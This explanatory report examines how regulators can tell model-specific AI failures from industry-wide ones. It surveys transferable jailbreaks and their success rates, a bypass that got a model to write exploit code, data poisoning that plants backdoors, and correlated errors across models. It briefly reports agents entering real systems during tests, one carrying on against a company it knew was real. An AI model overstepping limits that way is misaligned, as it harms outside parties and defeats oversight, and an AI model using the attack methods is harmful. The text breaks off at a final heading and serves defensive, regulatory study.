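# Telling model-specific failures from industry-wide failures with pooled frontier AI incident reports

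## What common-mode failures are and where incident reports come from

A common-mode failure occurs when a shared cause makes several separate systems fail in the same way. Nuclear regulators have pooled records of such failures since the 1990s. The idea now applies to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, because a few companies build them from similar data, with similar methods and sometimes with the same suppliers. When a regulator receives a report that one company's model has caused harm, it has to decide whether the problem is limited to that company or shared across the industry.

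The right response to a failure depends on whether other companies' models share the fault. If only one model has it, its developer can withdraw or repair that model and nobody else needs to act. If other companies' models have it too, their developers all need a warning, preferably before those models fail. A regulator who mistakes a shared fault for a local one leaves the other developers exposed. The opposite mistake is usually less harmful, but it sends engineers at several firms looking for a fault they don't have, and they will probably read the next warning less carefully.

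Engineering vocabularies differ in how strictly they define common-mode failure. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers failures that happen in the same manner and come from a single event or cause. IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures*, which takes its definition from an ISO technical report, requires only the same manner and notes that the causes may differ. The stricter definition suits a regulator better because two models that fail alike for unrelated reasons need separate repairs, and a warning about one cause doesn't help fix the other model. The IEC also defines common cause failure, in which a single cause makes several items fail that would otherwise be considered independent, and notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. A bank that uses one developer's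 model to check another's work is relying on that independence.

### How far a failure reaches

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Safeguards are measures to keep the finished model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past those safeguards. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where a model can run code or practise cyberattacks without affecting real systems.

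A failure can reach one model, one developer, the customers of one supplier, or the whole industry. The examples here are invented.

| Reach | Invented example | Who can remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One model | After an update, one version of a coding model deletes files that users asked it to archive. The previous version and rival models archive them correctly. | The developer, by repairing that version |
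| One developer | A firm trains all its models with an in-house scoring program that gives full marks for closing a support ticket. Every model it makes learns to close tickets it has not resolved. | The developer, by changing how it trains |
| Customers of one supplier | A vendor's filter for dangerous chemistry questions stops reading Portuguese. Every developer that bought the filter lets those questions through. | The vendor |
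| Whole industry | A popular web page gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine. Every developer pretrains on the page, and every model repeats the dose. | Whoever corrects the page, and then each developer |

The filter and medicine failures are common-mode failures because they affect more than one company. The filter failure is a narrower kind, called a shared-supplier failure, that doesn't affect developers that built their own filters.

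When the first developer reports that its model answered a dangerous chemistry question in Portuguese, the report would read much the same whether the developer had bought the faulty filter or written it itself. To tell whether the failure could affect other developers, the regulator has to know who else bought the filter. Even a widely circulated attack may work on only some models. When the research group FAR.AI tried widely accessible jailbreaks on frontier systems for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some systems resisted the families of jailbreak it tested, while others had numerous weaknesses.

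### When two incidents are the same failure

To determine how far a failure reaches, we first need a rule for when two incidents count as the same failure. A workable rule is to group two incidents together if the same concrete fix would have prevented both.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this test for a different purpose, to tell a developer when it has tested a system enough. That depends on the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Under one of the paper's definitions, a failure is new if the mitigations already in place for earlier failures would not address it. The method works equally well if new failures are instead identified with a fixed list of categories or a measure of how similar two failures are.

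Software security uses the same idea. The CVE Program maintains the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the people who add entries constantly have to decide whether they have found one flaw or two. NIST, the US standards agency, frames this as whether a bug can be fixed independently of other bugs. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) call for a single entry when several products are vulnerable because they contain the same faulty code, and separate entries when products have the same kind of flaw but no code in common.

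A subtler CVE rule covers products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product. If the other product can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets a separate entry; otherwise, one entry covers them all. Applied to AI, this would mean that if ten developers connected their models to the same browsing tool and all ignored its safe configuration, they would have ten separate failures. That feels slightly wrong, because a safer default would have prevented all ten, and under another CVE rule insecure default settings should generally count as vulnerabilities themselves. The rules also list the meaning of "independently fixable" as a matter for human judgement.

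The rules favour separate entries when it's unclear whether products share the vulnerable code. This does little harm in a catalogue, because the editors can merge entries later. A regulator with the same habit would see a string of isolated faults at separate companies and might not re-examine them.

A habit that a model picked up in training can't be patched in one place, as a software flaw usually can, so each developer has to retrain or filter its own model. The medicine example is still one failure, however many repairs it now takes, because the test concerns prevention. If somebody had corrected the web page before the developers collected it, no model would have learned the wrong dose. The CVE Program applies the same reasoning to shared code libraries. A flaw in a library gets one entry, even though every product that uses the library may need its own update.

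The test also constrains how a failure is described, because wording alone can make it look industry-wide or model-specific. Suppose one developer's agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) deletes a customer's backups while freeing disk space, and a month later a rival's agent wipes a database table while tidying up. Described as "an agent destroyed data without permission", the two look like one industry-wide failure, but that description is too broad to identify a concrete fix. Described as "version 4.1 deleted a folder named old_backups", the first incident will never match another, and at that level of detail every failure looks specific to one model. A useful description is less general than the first and less narrow than the second, and it includes the cause that a fix would address. For example, both agents may have sent their commands through the same open-source tool, whose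 default setting skips the confirmation step. Changing that default would then have prevented both incidents. If the rival wrote its own tool, the two incidents only look alike.

Automatic sorting doesn't remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues took 5,001 recorded sessions of coding agents, had a language model describe what went wrong in the failed ones, and grouped the descriptions by similarity. At most 1,033 sessions had failed, and the grouping produced 538 categories, fewer than two sessions per category on average. That was fine for comparing statistical methods, but a regulator who sorted reports so finely would have trouble spotting repeated failures. The field also has no agreed standard for how finely to sort failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unsolved question.

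### Three layers of cause

Incidents rarely have only one cause, though the discussion so far has assumed they do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts contributing factors into system factors (choices in design and development), contextual factors (what the agent encountered while working) and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding information. In one of its examples, an agent reads a web page containing malicious text that hijacks its goals. Better screening of what the agent reads and blocking known malicious sites would both help, and either might have been enough on its own.

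Reach is easier to judge if we divide the causes into what triggered the incident, what failed to contain it, and how the model behaved. Suppose the malicious page contains an instruction to email out a customer list, and the agent follows it. The trigger is a public page that any developer's agent might visit, so it reaches the whole industry. The containment failure was in a vendor's outgoing mail filter, which missed the list, so it reaches the vendor's customers. If tests show that this version of the model follows instructions in web pages far more often than its predecessor or competing models do, the behaviour is specific to this model.

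The incident is both model-specific and common-mode, and the same-fix test gives a clear answer only when applied to one layer at a time. The vendor's other customers need a warning about the filter even though their own models might have ignored the page. In each of the four 2026 incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has assessed, the same outside partner's misconfigured test environment left internet access open. Yet one model stopped when it realised its target was real, while another carried on against a company it had correctly identified as real.

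Behaviour is the hardest layer to classify as model-specific or industry-wide. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out that cognitive errors are closest to the incident but arise from system and contextual factors. A model's recklessness may therefore come from a training method that several developers use, even if only one of them has reported the behaviour.

### Who files reports, and why there are few

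An incident report, or filing, is a developer's notice to a public body that one of its models caused harm or nearly did. Reports come too late to prevent the first harm, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says they help limit further harm, expose systemic weaknesses in existing controls and guide repairs.

Developers file the reports mainly because they know the most. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, describe regulators as short of in-house expertise and hindered by trade secrecy and a limited view of proprietary systems. But a developer doesn't know everything that bears on a failure's reach. It may not know who else buys from its vendor, and the vendor may never hear of the incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, expect knowledge of AI incidents to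 be scattered along the supply chain, and they offer aviation as a model. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, technicians, dispatchers and other groups. Public databases also collect AI incidents from news stories and public submissions, but Wei and Heim find that they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

Few reports are filed, partly because the American states with reporting laws for frontier developers (California, New York and Illinois) require reports only of a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". Gailmard and colleagues argue that mandatory reporting should begin with well-defined, severe events, and that voluntary reports can cover the rest, because broad or vague duties discourage reporters or overwhelm the regulator with poor data. But Wei and Heim point out that a company that fears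 a fine will not volunteer its mistakes to the agency that imposes fines.

Most near misses in AI go uncollected. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for gathering them, although mature high-risk industries routinely use them to detect problems. That gap makes shared causes much harder to identify. Wei and Heim distinguish an incident, which harmed or could have harmed someone, from a hazard, a flaw that could lead to an incident in the wrong circumstances. The filter that does not work in Portuguese is a hazard at every company that bought it. It leads to an incident only where someone asks a question that triggers the flaw, so five companies can have the same fault and produce only one report between them.

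Developers also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Many governments also have no established channel for reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

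The nuclear industry's experience suggests that better reporting in one place would not be enough, since its regulators have long had thorough records and still pool them. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that nine countries share, covering about 48 per cent of the world's reactors. The database tracks groups of similar components that do the same job in one plant, such as its emergency diesel generators. A shared cause impairs two or more components in a group about 0.01 times a year, so someone watching a single group would wait roughly a century for one case. The pool holds 2,197 events from some 209,000 group-years, and in only 173 of them did every component in the group fail. With that many cases, the member countries could see that these complete failures came mostly from human actions in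 designing or operating the equipment, not from manufacturing defects.

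## Attacks that work on several developers' models

A transferable jailbreak is an input that defeats one model's safeguards and also works on models it was not designed for. Attackers often develop these jailbreaks on open-weight models, which anyone can download and probe in private, and then try them on closed models, which run only on the developer's servers. The closed model's developer may therefore see no sign of an attack until someone tries it on their model.

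In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a program that searches for a string of text that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added after it. They built strings using two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on larger closed models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports success rates of over 45 per cent on Claude-1 and GPT-4 and over 85 per cent on GPT-3.5.

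### Why an attack carries over

A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and computes its answer from them. If two models represent text in similar ways, an input that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They then collected ten answers to each input from every model, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much it helped with the harmful request. When comparing two models, they measured an input's strength on the first by its average score and its success on the second by its highest score.

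They measured similarity using only harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. For each model, they linked each of 10,000 prompts to the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. They then divided the number of links that two models shared by the number that appeared in either model. Two models with identical links would score 1, but few pairs scored above 0.5.

The researchers checked how well an input's strength on a source model predicted its success on a target model, across all 380 source-target pairs. It predicted well in every pair with highly similar representations and in some pairs with dissimilar ones, so similar representations seem to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

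That correlation could just reflect similar training data among related models. Angell and colleagues therefore also changed the similarity directly, training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions in three pairs from different families. In one pair the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and in all three, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it had imitated. This is better evidence that similarity causes transfer, although imitation also changes other things, such as the model's style. An attacker can also use this method to build a better practice target for a closed model while asking the closed model only harmless questions.

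Attacks also transfer because developers use similar safety training. Most teach refusal with some mix of example answers and rewards for preferred answers. Angell and colleagues cite earlier work which found that refusal in several open models depended on a single direction in the internal representations, and that suppressing that direction stopped the models from refusing. If different developers' training produces the same simple mechanism, one kind of attack could disable it in all their models.

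Other attacks exploit abilities that every good model has. Some put the request inside a role-play, and others translate it into a rare language or encode it in unusual characters. A model that could not follow a role-play would be immune to the first kind but less useful, so developers can't simply remove that ability.

### How often attacks transfer

Success rates vary widely with the target model. They can be very high between open models. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), attacks selected on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) worked 83 to 91 per cent of the time on five smaller models from Google and DeepSeek. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports a 92 per cent success rate from a 70-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one, and also high rates on closed frontier models, with no adaptation. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports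 a success rate above 50 per cent on an image generator that the attack was not built for.

Other attempts on frontier models have failed. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack image built on a small Qwen model. GPT-5 gave harmful answers 26 per cent of the time with the image and 24 per cent with no attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30 per cent with no attack to 20 per cent with the image. If an incident report omits the no-attack rate, readers could easily blame an attack for failures that would have happened anyway.

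*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of agents that handle payments, gives the clearest counts because it ran every attack against all 14 models. At its middle levels of difficulty, 83 of 2,809 attacks got at least one model to make an unauthorized payment. Of these, 43 worked on only one model, 28 on two, and 12 on three to five.

The 83 attacks succeeded 140 times in all. Given one of those successes, the chance that the same attack also worked on any one of the other 13 models was about 9 per cent. For an attack picked at random from all 2,809, the chance of success on a given model was under 0.4 per cent. A regulator who hears of a successful attack should therefore expect most other models to resist it, but each is still about 25 times as likely to fail against that attack as against one picked at random.

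At the top level of the benchmark in *APort Vault*, the agent's own instructions told it to comply. At that level, 386 of 853 multi-turn attacks worked on at least one model, and 13 of them worked on thirteen models. The paper attributes this to the instruction rather than to better attacks. If several companies copied such an instruction into their products, the resulting incidents would look like a transferable jailbreak, and investigators who looked for the cause in the attacker's wording would not find it.

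*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the emails, web pages or code that an agent reads. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several developers' models, which the researchers take as a sign of a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. But 95 successful attacks on a Qwen model worked on none of the closed models. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on the next, so the results may overstate how well unmodified attacks transfer between models.

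Evidence that every model can be broken does not by itself show that attacks transfer between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates near 100 per cent across diverse models. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, describes tests in which researchers at Cisco, the networking company, got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns. Both results could occur even if each model needed a different attack. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 500 attempts on a model has a 92 per cent chance of breaking it at least once.

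### Whether one developer's models share more weak points

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, February 2026) provides data relevant to whether two models from the same company share more weaknesses than models from rival companies. It maps prompts onto a 25-by-25 grid of 625 cells. One axis is how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other is how much authority the requester claims. A search program writes prompts, places each in its cell, and keeps the prompt in each cell that drew the most harmful answer. Two judge models score the harm from 0 to 1.

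The search tried about 15,000 prompts on each model. Llama-3-8B scored above 0.5, which counts as a failure, in 370 of the 394 cells that the search filled. Results differed widely between the two OpenAI models. GPT-OSS-20B failed in 146 of its 227 filled cells, or nearly two-thirds, and GPT-5-Mini failed in none of about 450.

The models also failed on different kinds of requests. Llama-3-8B failed on almost every kind, while GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly on direct requests and on those that claimed the greatest authority. The only pattern that all three models shared, across developers, was an abrupt change in harm score at certain levels of claimed authority.

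One pair of OpenAI models is too little evidence to settle whether models from the same company usually resemble each other. The maps also don't measure transfer directly. Munshi and colleagues ran a separate search on each model, so two models that failed in the same cell may have failed on different prompts.

### What limits transfer

Angell and colleagues recommend defences outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. An attack that exploits a similarity between two models still has to get past each company's classifiers. This protection is weaker if both companies buy their classifiers from the same vendor.

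A dispute in June 2026 shows how classifiers make it harder to judge an attack's reach. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released that week. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company had withdrawn both.

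According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass. By Anthropic's account, the safeguard failure was specific to Fable 5, but the output was available across the industry. If the government looked at only one of these, it could have overestimated or underestimated how widely the problem extended. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the incident. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the severity contested and says that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had reportedly jailbroken Fable 5.

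The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. It does not protect other companies' users. *PAST2HARM* makes the same point about image generators, and adds that fixing one model may not protect even the same developer's other models.

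A developer may also report an attack as fixed when it has stopped only the version it received. InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026) reports that the British firm Mindgard found a way to make ChatGPT produce prohibited images. OpenAI added protections after Mindgard contacted the BBC, but Mindgard says it got past them with minimal changes to its wording.

A new model version can break an old attack by accident, because retraining changes how the model responds. Similarly, *APort Vault* concludes that switching to another model would probably defeat a known attack but give no general protection.

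### What a transferable attack looks like in reports

On March 6, 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, which handles software vulnerability disclosures at Carnegie Mellon University, began notifying AI companies of two jailbreaks. Both worked on several services with almost the same wording. The center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the first affected services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral, and that the second affected all of these except Meta's.

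When the centre published its note on April 25, its table of responses contained one statement, from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw. The table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, which contradicts the note's own list. Six other companies had sent no statement, and Microsoft does not appear in the table. A regulator with only the companies' responses would have seen one report, from a company that appeared unaffected. The centre knew how far the jailbreaks reached because outside researchers had reported them.

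Three months earlier, CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) recorded a jailbreak against one product. Such a record could reflect either a model-specific failure or a transferable attack that nobody had tried on other models.

When one developer reports a jailbreak and its rivals report nothing, the rivals' safeguards may have stopped the attack, or perhaps nobody has tried it on their models yet. The attack may also have worked without anyone noticing, or caused too little harm to count as a critical safety incident. The regulator can ask the other developers to search their logs and can arrange to try the attack on their models, but both steps depend on the first report's description of the attack.

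| Detail in the report | How it helps an analyst |
|---|---|
| Where the input entered: a user's message, web page, file or image | Shows which other products accept such input and which logs to search |
| General method, such as role-play or false authority, and number of turns | Still matches after the attacker rewords the prompt |
| Which safeguard failed: the model's own refusal, a classifier or a limit on its tools | Separates a weakness that rivals may share from a fault in one company's filter |
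| Model version, settings and the instructions the deployer gave it | Allows a fair repeat, and exposes cases where the instructions were the cause |
| Number of attempts and successes, with and without the attack | Shows whether the attack made any difference |
| The model on which the attacker developed it, if known | An attack built on someone else's model has already transferred once |
| A hash, which is a short code computed from the exact text | Finds identical copies in other developers' logs without revealing the prompt |

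Dziemian and colleagues used hashes to remove duplicate attacks from their data. But changing one character produces a different hash, so a search by hash would miss a rewording as slight as Mindgard's. An incident report therefore also has to describe the attack's general method.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which IT Brief New Zealand says runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack task it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. None of these measures shows how many developers' models are vulnerable, so a regulator would have to ask for that number separately.

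The exact prompt is the most useful thing to share for testing other models, but also the most dangerous, because it works on every model that nobody has fixed. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. They gave the full set only to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and published the 95 Qwen attacks that had worked on no closed model. The public therefore did not get any attack known to work on a closed model. But companies also did not receive the attacks that had worked only on a rival's closed model, so only the two government bodies could check whether those attacks worked on other companies' models.

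A regulator could send every developer the general method and the hash at once, and release the full prompt only to a trusted tester and to developers whose models the tester has shown to be vulnerable. It would still need to set a publication date, because waiting for everyone to patch may mean waiting forever. Nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The CERT Coordination Center gave the first companies it notified 50 days before it published its descriptions, but it gave X only 17.

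## Shared training data and methods

An attack made for one developer's model works on another's only if both models have the weakness it exploits. Developers train their models separately and keep most of the details secret, but they collect much of the same text and use similar methods, so their models can pick up the same fault. Such a fault can also do harm without an attacker, as when every model repeats the wrong dose of a medicine.

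The best evidence for how models come to share a fault comes from experiments in which researchers change a model's training and check whether the fault appears. Most studies instead compare finished models and find resemblances. These are only suggestive, because models from different developers have many things in common, any of which could explain a resemblance.

### How separately trained models acquire the same fault

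Developers all pretrain on large parts of the public web, so a mistake that is common there can end up in every model. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek on facts about writing systems, such as which way a script runs and whether its signs stand for sounds. The models were right between 74.5 and 81.5 per cent of the time. Even after allowing for how common each feature is, all four tended to wrongly attribute the same features to some scripts and to miss the same features in others. Shared web text would produce this pattern across four companies' models, whereas training peculiar to one company would not. Similar training methods might also produce it, so the evidence that shared data is the cause is only suggestive.

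*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that three developers' models misjudged the likelihood of future events in much the same subject areas as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed. The models may have learned this bias from human writing, although the comparison covers only five subject areas. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) proves that two models will respond alike if they learned from similar text, fit it closely, and receive prompts of a kind that the text covered. The paper presents this theoretical result as a possible explanation for similar behaviour, not as a finding about real models.

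The evidence is causal for deliberately planted faults. Poisoning means adding harmful documents to a model's training text. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiment of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They wrote documents that began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. They then trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 of these documents.

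A hundred poisoned documents had no effect, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

If the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the training data does not, 250 documents in a source that every developer collects could compromise large and small models alike, even though people had assumed that an enormous collection of text would dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues did not test whether documents planted in a shared source would compromise different developers' models. A developer's filters might remove the documents, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from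 English to German. Anthropic also says the main result concerns simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour. But the researchers got a similar result when they fine-tuned a finished Llama model (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples). With enough poisoned examples, the model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

A backdoor shared by several developers' models would be hard to recognise from incident reports. Every affected model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger, so the first report would come from whichever company's users happened to use it first. Unless that report included the trigger, the other developers could test their own models thoroughly and find nothing.

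Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, either deliberately, to give a cheaper model the abilities of a better one, or unintentionally, because the web now contains so much generated text. In the imitation experiment by Angell and colleagues, copying harmless answers was enough to make jailbreaks transfer more often, which is causal evidence that this kind of training spreads weaknesses. But developers seldom disclose whose outputs they have used, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the resemblance between frontier models comes from copying. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which training on generated text made a model's answers less varied, but this is weaker evidence because two models can each become repetitive without becoming alike.

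After pretraining, most developers have people compare a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind they prefer. If raters at different companies reward the same habits, such as sounding confident, the models will learn the same habits. The evidence for this is mostly suggestive. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one example of each of 96 things, such as a language, a dance or a colour. Answers became more conventional across successive releases from six major developers, but newer models also differ from older ones in size and training data, which could also explain the change.

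*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect because it compares models at successive stages of two training processes. The later stages generally made different models' answers more similar in meaning, but made their wording and layout more similar in some cases and less similar in others. These results do not concern harmful behaviour, so they show at most that feedback training can make models alike in some respects.

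Reinforcement learning could produce a more dangerous shared fault. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing a task regardless of how it does so, the agent may learn to work around obstacles, including restrictions that protect other people. If several developers train this way, their agents could share the same disregard for limits. The main evidence is that agents from several developers entered real systems during tests in 2026, which is suggestive at best. Causal evidence would require training the same agent with and without such rewards at more than one company. Anthropic has searched its own training for the cause of its incidents but doesn't have access to its competitors' training.

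Competition may lead developers to make similar choices even if they share no data. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) shows mathematically that developers with similar technology who compete on the same public rankings will tend to invest in the same abilities. They would presumably neglect the same things too. The paper's result applies to a simplified market and is not based on measurements.

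### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the study counted how often they chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | Same wrong answer, observed average |
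|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 33 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12.7 per cent | 42.3 per cent |

Two models from the same company agreed only slightly more often than two from different companies. After allowing for accuracy, the difference was 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On questions like Helm's, a mistake by one company's model is therefore almost as good a reason to suspect other companies' models as to suspect that company's other models. This fits the wide gap between the two OpenAI models that Munshi and colleagues mapped.

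More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so frontier models may share more mistakes than the average pair in the study. Some pairs also agreed for no visible reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An undisclosed common component would explain this. A regulator relying on public information to decide which models were related would have treated these two as unrelated.

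The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often that happens, which matters more for incidents. Pairwise error correlation does measure this, but it is hard to interpret because two models with nothing in common would still both miss the hardest questions.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But the method can hide real similarity. OpenAI's models looked nearly independent when the researchers analysed them alone, because any question they all missed counted as difficult. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They could not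 tell whether the models on Helm are independent or so alike that the method fails. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

The dispute matters more for choosing repairs than for deciding whom a regulator should warn. If a competitor's model is going to fail, its developer needs to know, even if it will fail only because the task is hard. But if difficulty is the whole explanation, there is no faulty document or training method to remove, and each developer has to improve its own model.

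The correlations in Spiro's forecasting study look even higher. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

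Part of the correlation between the models' errors comes from the way Spiro measured error, because both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

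Computer code allows a cleaner test, because researchers can run each program on many inputs. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20, they would share 10 × 20 / 100 = 2 failures by chance, on average. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. They found that programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict.

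They then measured how much this reduces the benefit of using several models. In a simulation, five programs voted on each answer, which raised the share of problems solved correctly from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all the programs, the figure fell below 30 per cent. Using several models therefore helped, but much less than a customer would expect if they assumed the models failed independently.

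Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty programs and found that some that failed different tests contained the same mistake. Incident reports could mislead in the same way if two developers describe different symptoms of one fault. But a shared mistake does not prove shared training, because the task itself can lead people or models into the same error. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently by people often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read an ambiguous specification in the same way.

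One way to look for a common cause is to test whether the same fix works on both models. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, had a large model study a small model's coding mistakes and write brief advice on avoiding them. In some cases the advice also improved a different small model's results. Under the same-fix test, this would point to a shared failure if the advice had corrected the same mistakes in both small models. But general advice, such as "check the types of the inputs", might help two models with different faults.

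In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to use models' answers to ordinary questions to predict which models are likely to fail together. They put two models' answers through a file-compression program, which can store the answers in less space together than separately if they share patterns. They compared 38 models this way, correcting for length and for how often each character appeared.

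On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models whose answers had fewer patterns in common also chose the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation was −0.216 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, so the method predicts only a small part of the variation between pairs. It needs only the models' answers, which a regulator can collect without any developer's cooperation. It could help decide which models to test first after an incident, but it could not show that the others are free of the same failure.

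### Whether models are becoming more alike

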